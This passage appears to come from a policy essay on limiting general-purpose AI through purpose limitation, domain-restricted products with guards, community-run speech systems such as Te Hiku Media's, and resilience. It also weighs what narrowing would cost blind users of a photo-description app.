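European data protection law generally bars an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible purpose. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose extending this rule to trained models. Whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose, and nobody could then use it for anything else.

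Suppose a hospital records patients' voices, with their consent, and trains a model to detect signs of depression. It sells the model, but not the recordings, to an insurer, which uses it to score people who phone for a quote. If nobody can recover personal data from the model, data protection law may not restrict the sale. The patients' consent does not protect the callers, who can be harmed even though they gave the hospital no data. A purpose limit on the model would forbid the sale.

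This purpose limit is stricter than the AI Act, which lets a company give a system a new purpose if the company takes on the provider's duties. Under a purpose limit, Nabla could not have built a medical tool on OpenAI's Whisper, whose licence permits any use, unless OpenAI had included medicine in Whisper's purpose. In that case, OpenAI would have had a reason to test Whisper on patients.

The proposal works badly for general-purpose models. A purpose as broad as "helping people with text" would exclude almost nothing, but requiring one specific task would prevent developers from releasing general-purpose models at all. As a compromise, the regulator could require a list of permitted uses, which the developer could extend by supplying evidence for each new use.

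Some reuse is also beneficial. Researchers often adapt a model trained for one language or disease to another for which they have little data, and a strict limit would make this harder for small groups, who cannot afford to train their own. The limit would also be hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model. It is most promising for narrow models trained on sensitive data, where the purpose is clear and a hospital or public body controls access. In those cases, the limit could prevent allocative harm to people who have no idea that the model exists.

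### Keeping a general model inside a bounded domain

A company can also keep the general model but limit what it does in a particular product. Khlaaf proposes describing the product's operating conditions, as outlined earlier, and looking for ways the system might leave them. Khlaaf also points out that software fails differently from hardware. A valve wears out at random, at a rate engineers can measure, whereas a software fault has a definite cause and recurs whenever the same conditions do. A chatbot that misreads a dialect will therefore keep failing the people who speak it, and an average failure rate is of little use to them.

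Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* why a specific function makes safety work feasible. Engineers can foresee the hazards of a medical advice system from its task and setting, whereas the hazards of a general-purpose model include those of every function it might perform. Restricting a system to a specific function can also remove some hazards. A medical advice system has no need to discuss how to make chemical weapons, so its builders can prevent it from querying the underlying model about them.

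One proposal is to put a simpler, conventionally engineered program around the AI as a guard, which steps in when the AI is about to do something dangerous. Nobody would be expected to prove that the AI itself is reliable. A single guard for all conditions tends to step in too often or too crudely, so the proposal divides the operating conditions into small parts, or "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. For example, radar and emergency braking would protect a self-driving car in traffic, while on a highway cameras would look further ahead and the guard would control the speed. A separate detector would recognise the conditions and choose the guard, and engineers would also have to show that this detector was reliable.

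The idea is easy to apply to some uses of language models. A clinic could have ordinary software check every drug and dose in a draft letter against a fixed table and block anything not listed. The short list of acne treatments in the Utah pilot works much the same way. But no table lists what an asylum summary should contain, so a conventional program cannot detect that the summary has left out the soldiers' second visit.

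A second language model could look for omissions, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn against trusting such combinations too much. If two models each missed 10% of omissions independently, together they would miss only 1%. In practice, cases that are hard for one system are often hard for another, so the combined rate could be much closer to 10%. For example, two models trained on similar text may share a prejudice about a dialect.

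Often only a written instruction keeps a chatbot within its domain. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave 20 open-weight models specific roles and scored them on whether they answered questions within the role and refused those outside it. The best scored about 80%, and the Llama 3 models averaged 24%. Repeating the role alongside each question helped considerably. Newer models may do better, but a developer should not assume that a model will stay within its role because it was told to. It is safer to limit what the product can do, for example by not giving a medical chatbot access to a patient's full file.

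A filter that turns away questions outside the domain has a narrow task of its own, so testers can count its mistakes. They should also check whom it turns away. Suppose a housing charity's filter wrongly rejects 2% of tenancy questions in standard English and 8% of those in another dialect. About 200 questions in each would give a good chance of detecting the gap, by the formula used earlier. Without such a test, the charity might think its chatbot was very safe while some tenants got no answer.

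The conditions are hard to write down. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts can do this for systems they understand well but struggle with complex real-world ones, and proposes deriving the conditions from data instead. Such data would need careful checking if the system served the public. Older Black adults in the study described earlier sometimes fell silent when a speech recogniser failed them. If a company derived its operating conditions from recordings of people who kept talking, those conditions might not cover the speech of people who had stopped.

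Domain restriction is best suited to addressing quality-of-service harm and dangerous outputs that can be listed in advance. Companies can adopt it without waiting for a law, but those that do may lose users to a chatbot that answers everything, a concern raised at the MHRA's workshop.

### Building narrow and community-run systems

In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) object more to the chatbot as a product than to the models behind it. A search engine lists several sources, while a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer and leaves out the alternatives. Users can ask for anything, but they have to know what is missing before they can question the answer. The researchers prefer tools that do one defined part of a job, take specified inputs and produce results that people can inspect. The user would still frame the problem and judge the result.

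They propose that governments use their buying power to favour such tools in schools, hospitals and public offices. They also propose splitting larger systems into separate parts, so that auditors could test each part and organisations could replace any that performed badly. For example, a council could change the component that summarises care records without replacing its whole case-management system.

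Some mental health research supports the case for specialised tools. Ghosh and colleagues review studies in which carefully designed chatbots for low-intensity support had limited benefits under controlled conditions and with clear boundaries. Those findings do not transfer to a general assistant that people turn to in a crisis. However, a separate interface does not remove what the model has learned, and the hospital algorithm had no chat window. Ghosh and colleagues accept that narrower tools will reproduce existing harms if the same few companies control the computing power and data. They therefore also want public investment in computing and a say for affected communities.

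Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of a community in control of its own speech recognition project. It had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted to transcribe them. In 2018, it asked speakers to read sentences aloud through a website. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of labelled speech, as Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. The first speech recogniser trained on these recordings was 86% accurate. By 2024, according to the chip maker NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku used, accuracy had reached 92% for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes it with English.

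The defined use shaped the project from the start. Te Hiku knew whose speech it wanted to transcribe, could ask those people for recordings, and had staff who could hear when the output was wrong. Its licence allows others to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori, in effect a purpose limit chosen by the community. Whisper's developers took Māori speech from the internet along with other audio. In a 2023 essay, Te Hiku's team objected that outsiders were again profiting from the language without its speakers' agreement.

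The accuracy figures come from Te Hiku's own tests, not from a comparison with Whisper on the same recordings, so they do not prove that the narrow system is better. At 82% accuracy on mixed speech, the system also gets nearly one word in five wrong, and many Māori speakers switch between languages all the time. Even so, the project gives good reason to think that a few hundred hours of speech from willing people can be enough to build a useful tool.

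Other communities may find it hard to copy Te Hiku, which had an archive, technical staff and the trust of thousands of speakers. People who stammer, or who speak a dialect with no broadcaster, may have none of these. Community-run systems can reduce quality-of-service harm and give people control over their data, but they do little for someone whose employer or landlord chooses the software.

### Strengthening defences where harm occurs

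Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus instead on institutions and resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think people and institutions will determine how fast it changes society. They want to reform those institutions, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected protection against AI's risks.

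Phishing illustrates the reasoning. A model cannot reliably recognise a request for the kind of phishing email described earlier, but an email service can examine the sender and a browser can block the linked page. These defences work whichever model wrote the email, even one that a criminal has downloaded and altered. Every proposal to narrow general-purpose AI is weak on this point because it binds only those who comply.

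Resilience would help in several of the earlier cases. Detroit's rule against relying on a match and a photo line-up protects people whichever face recognition product the police use. A free lawyer who can obtain the summary and the transcript would help an asylum applicant whatever software the Home Office had used. Each safeguard applies to a particular decision, so it is compatible with a defined use. The disagreement is mainly about whether to focus on the AI system or on everything around it.

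Relying on resilience disadvantages marginalised groups, who have less of it to begin with. An uninsured patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot may not be able to see a doctor the same day, while a wealthy patient can. Bloomfield and Rushby treat resilience as suitable where some failures are acceptable, and note that recovery may involve considerable loss. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was arrested, and her release did not undo that. Resilience would work for marginalised groups only if governments funded legal aid, clinics and appeal bodies where resilience is scarcest, which costs more than publishing a warning.

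### What narrowing could cost

Some of the people whom general-purpose systems serve badly also benefit the most from them. A blind person may need to read a letter, choose a shirt and check whether milk has gone off, and no company would build a separate product for each task. Ghosh and colleagues concede that conversational systems benefit language learners, people who find ordinary computer interfaces difficult, and some disabled people.

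Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues measured one such benefit. In a 2024 study, 16 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an app that described their photographs, and rated their satisfaction with the descriptions at 2.76 out of 5 on average. In a later two-week study, 20 people used an app built on a general-purpose model that could also answer follow-up questions, and rated it 4.13. The improvement is large, but the model may not account for all of it because the participants and apps were different.

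Users can be satisfied with an app that makes mistakes. In the later study, the app gave wrong answers to 22.2% of follow-up requests and declined to answer another 10.8%. Some participants relied on it for the dosage of a medicine. A blind person may have no easy way to notice that the app has misread a label, so its mistakes can harm the same people it helps.

A rule that allowed only separately tested tasks would probably have kept this app off the market, or limited it to reading text and naming objects. Its users would then have gone back to asking a neighbour or using a less useful app. Refusing to answer people who ask a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer could also harm them, even though it is safe for the provider.

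The app's use is fairly easy to define, even though its tasks vary. Its makers know who will use it and how, and can test it on photographs that blind people have taken, which are often blurred or miss part of the object. VizWiz, a public collection, has held more than 31,000 questions about such photographs since 2018. Testers could group the questions by how much harm a mistake could do, and check far more answers about medicine labels than about the colour of a shirt. If the app proved unreliable on labels, it could read out the text with a warning or connect the user to a sighted volunteer, and still describe everything else.
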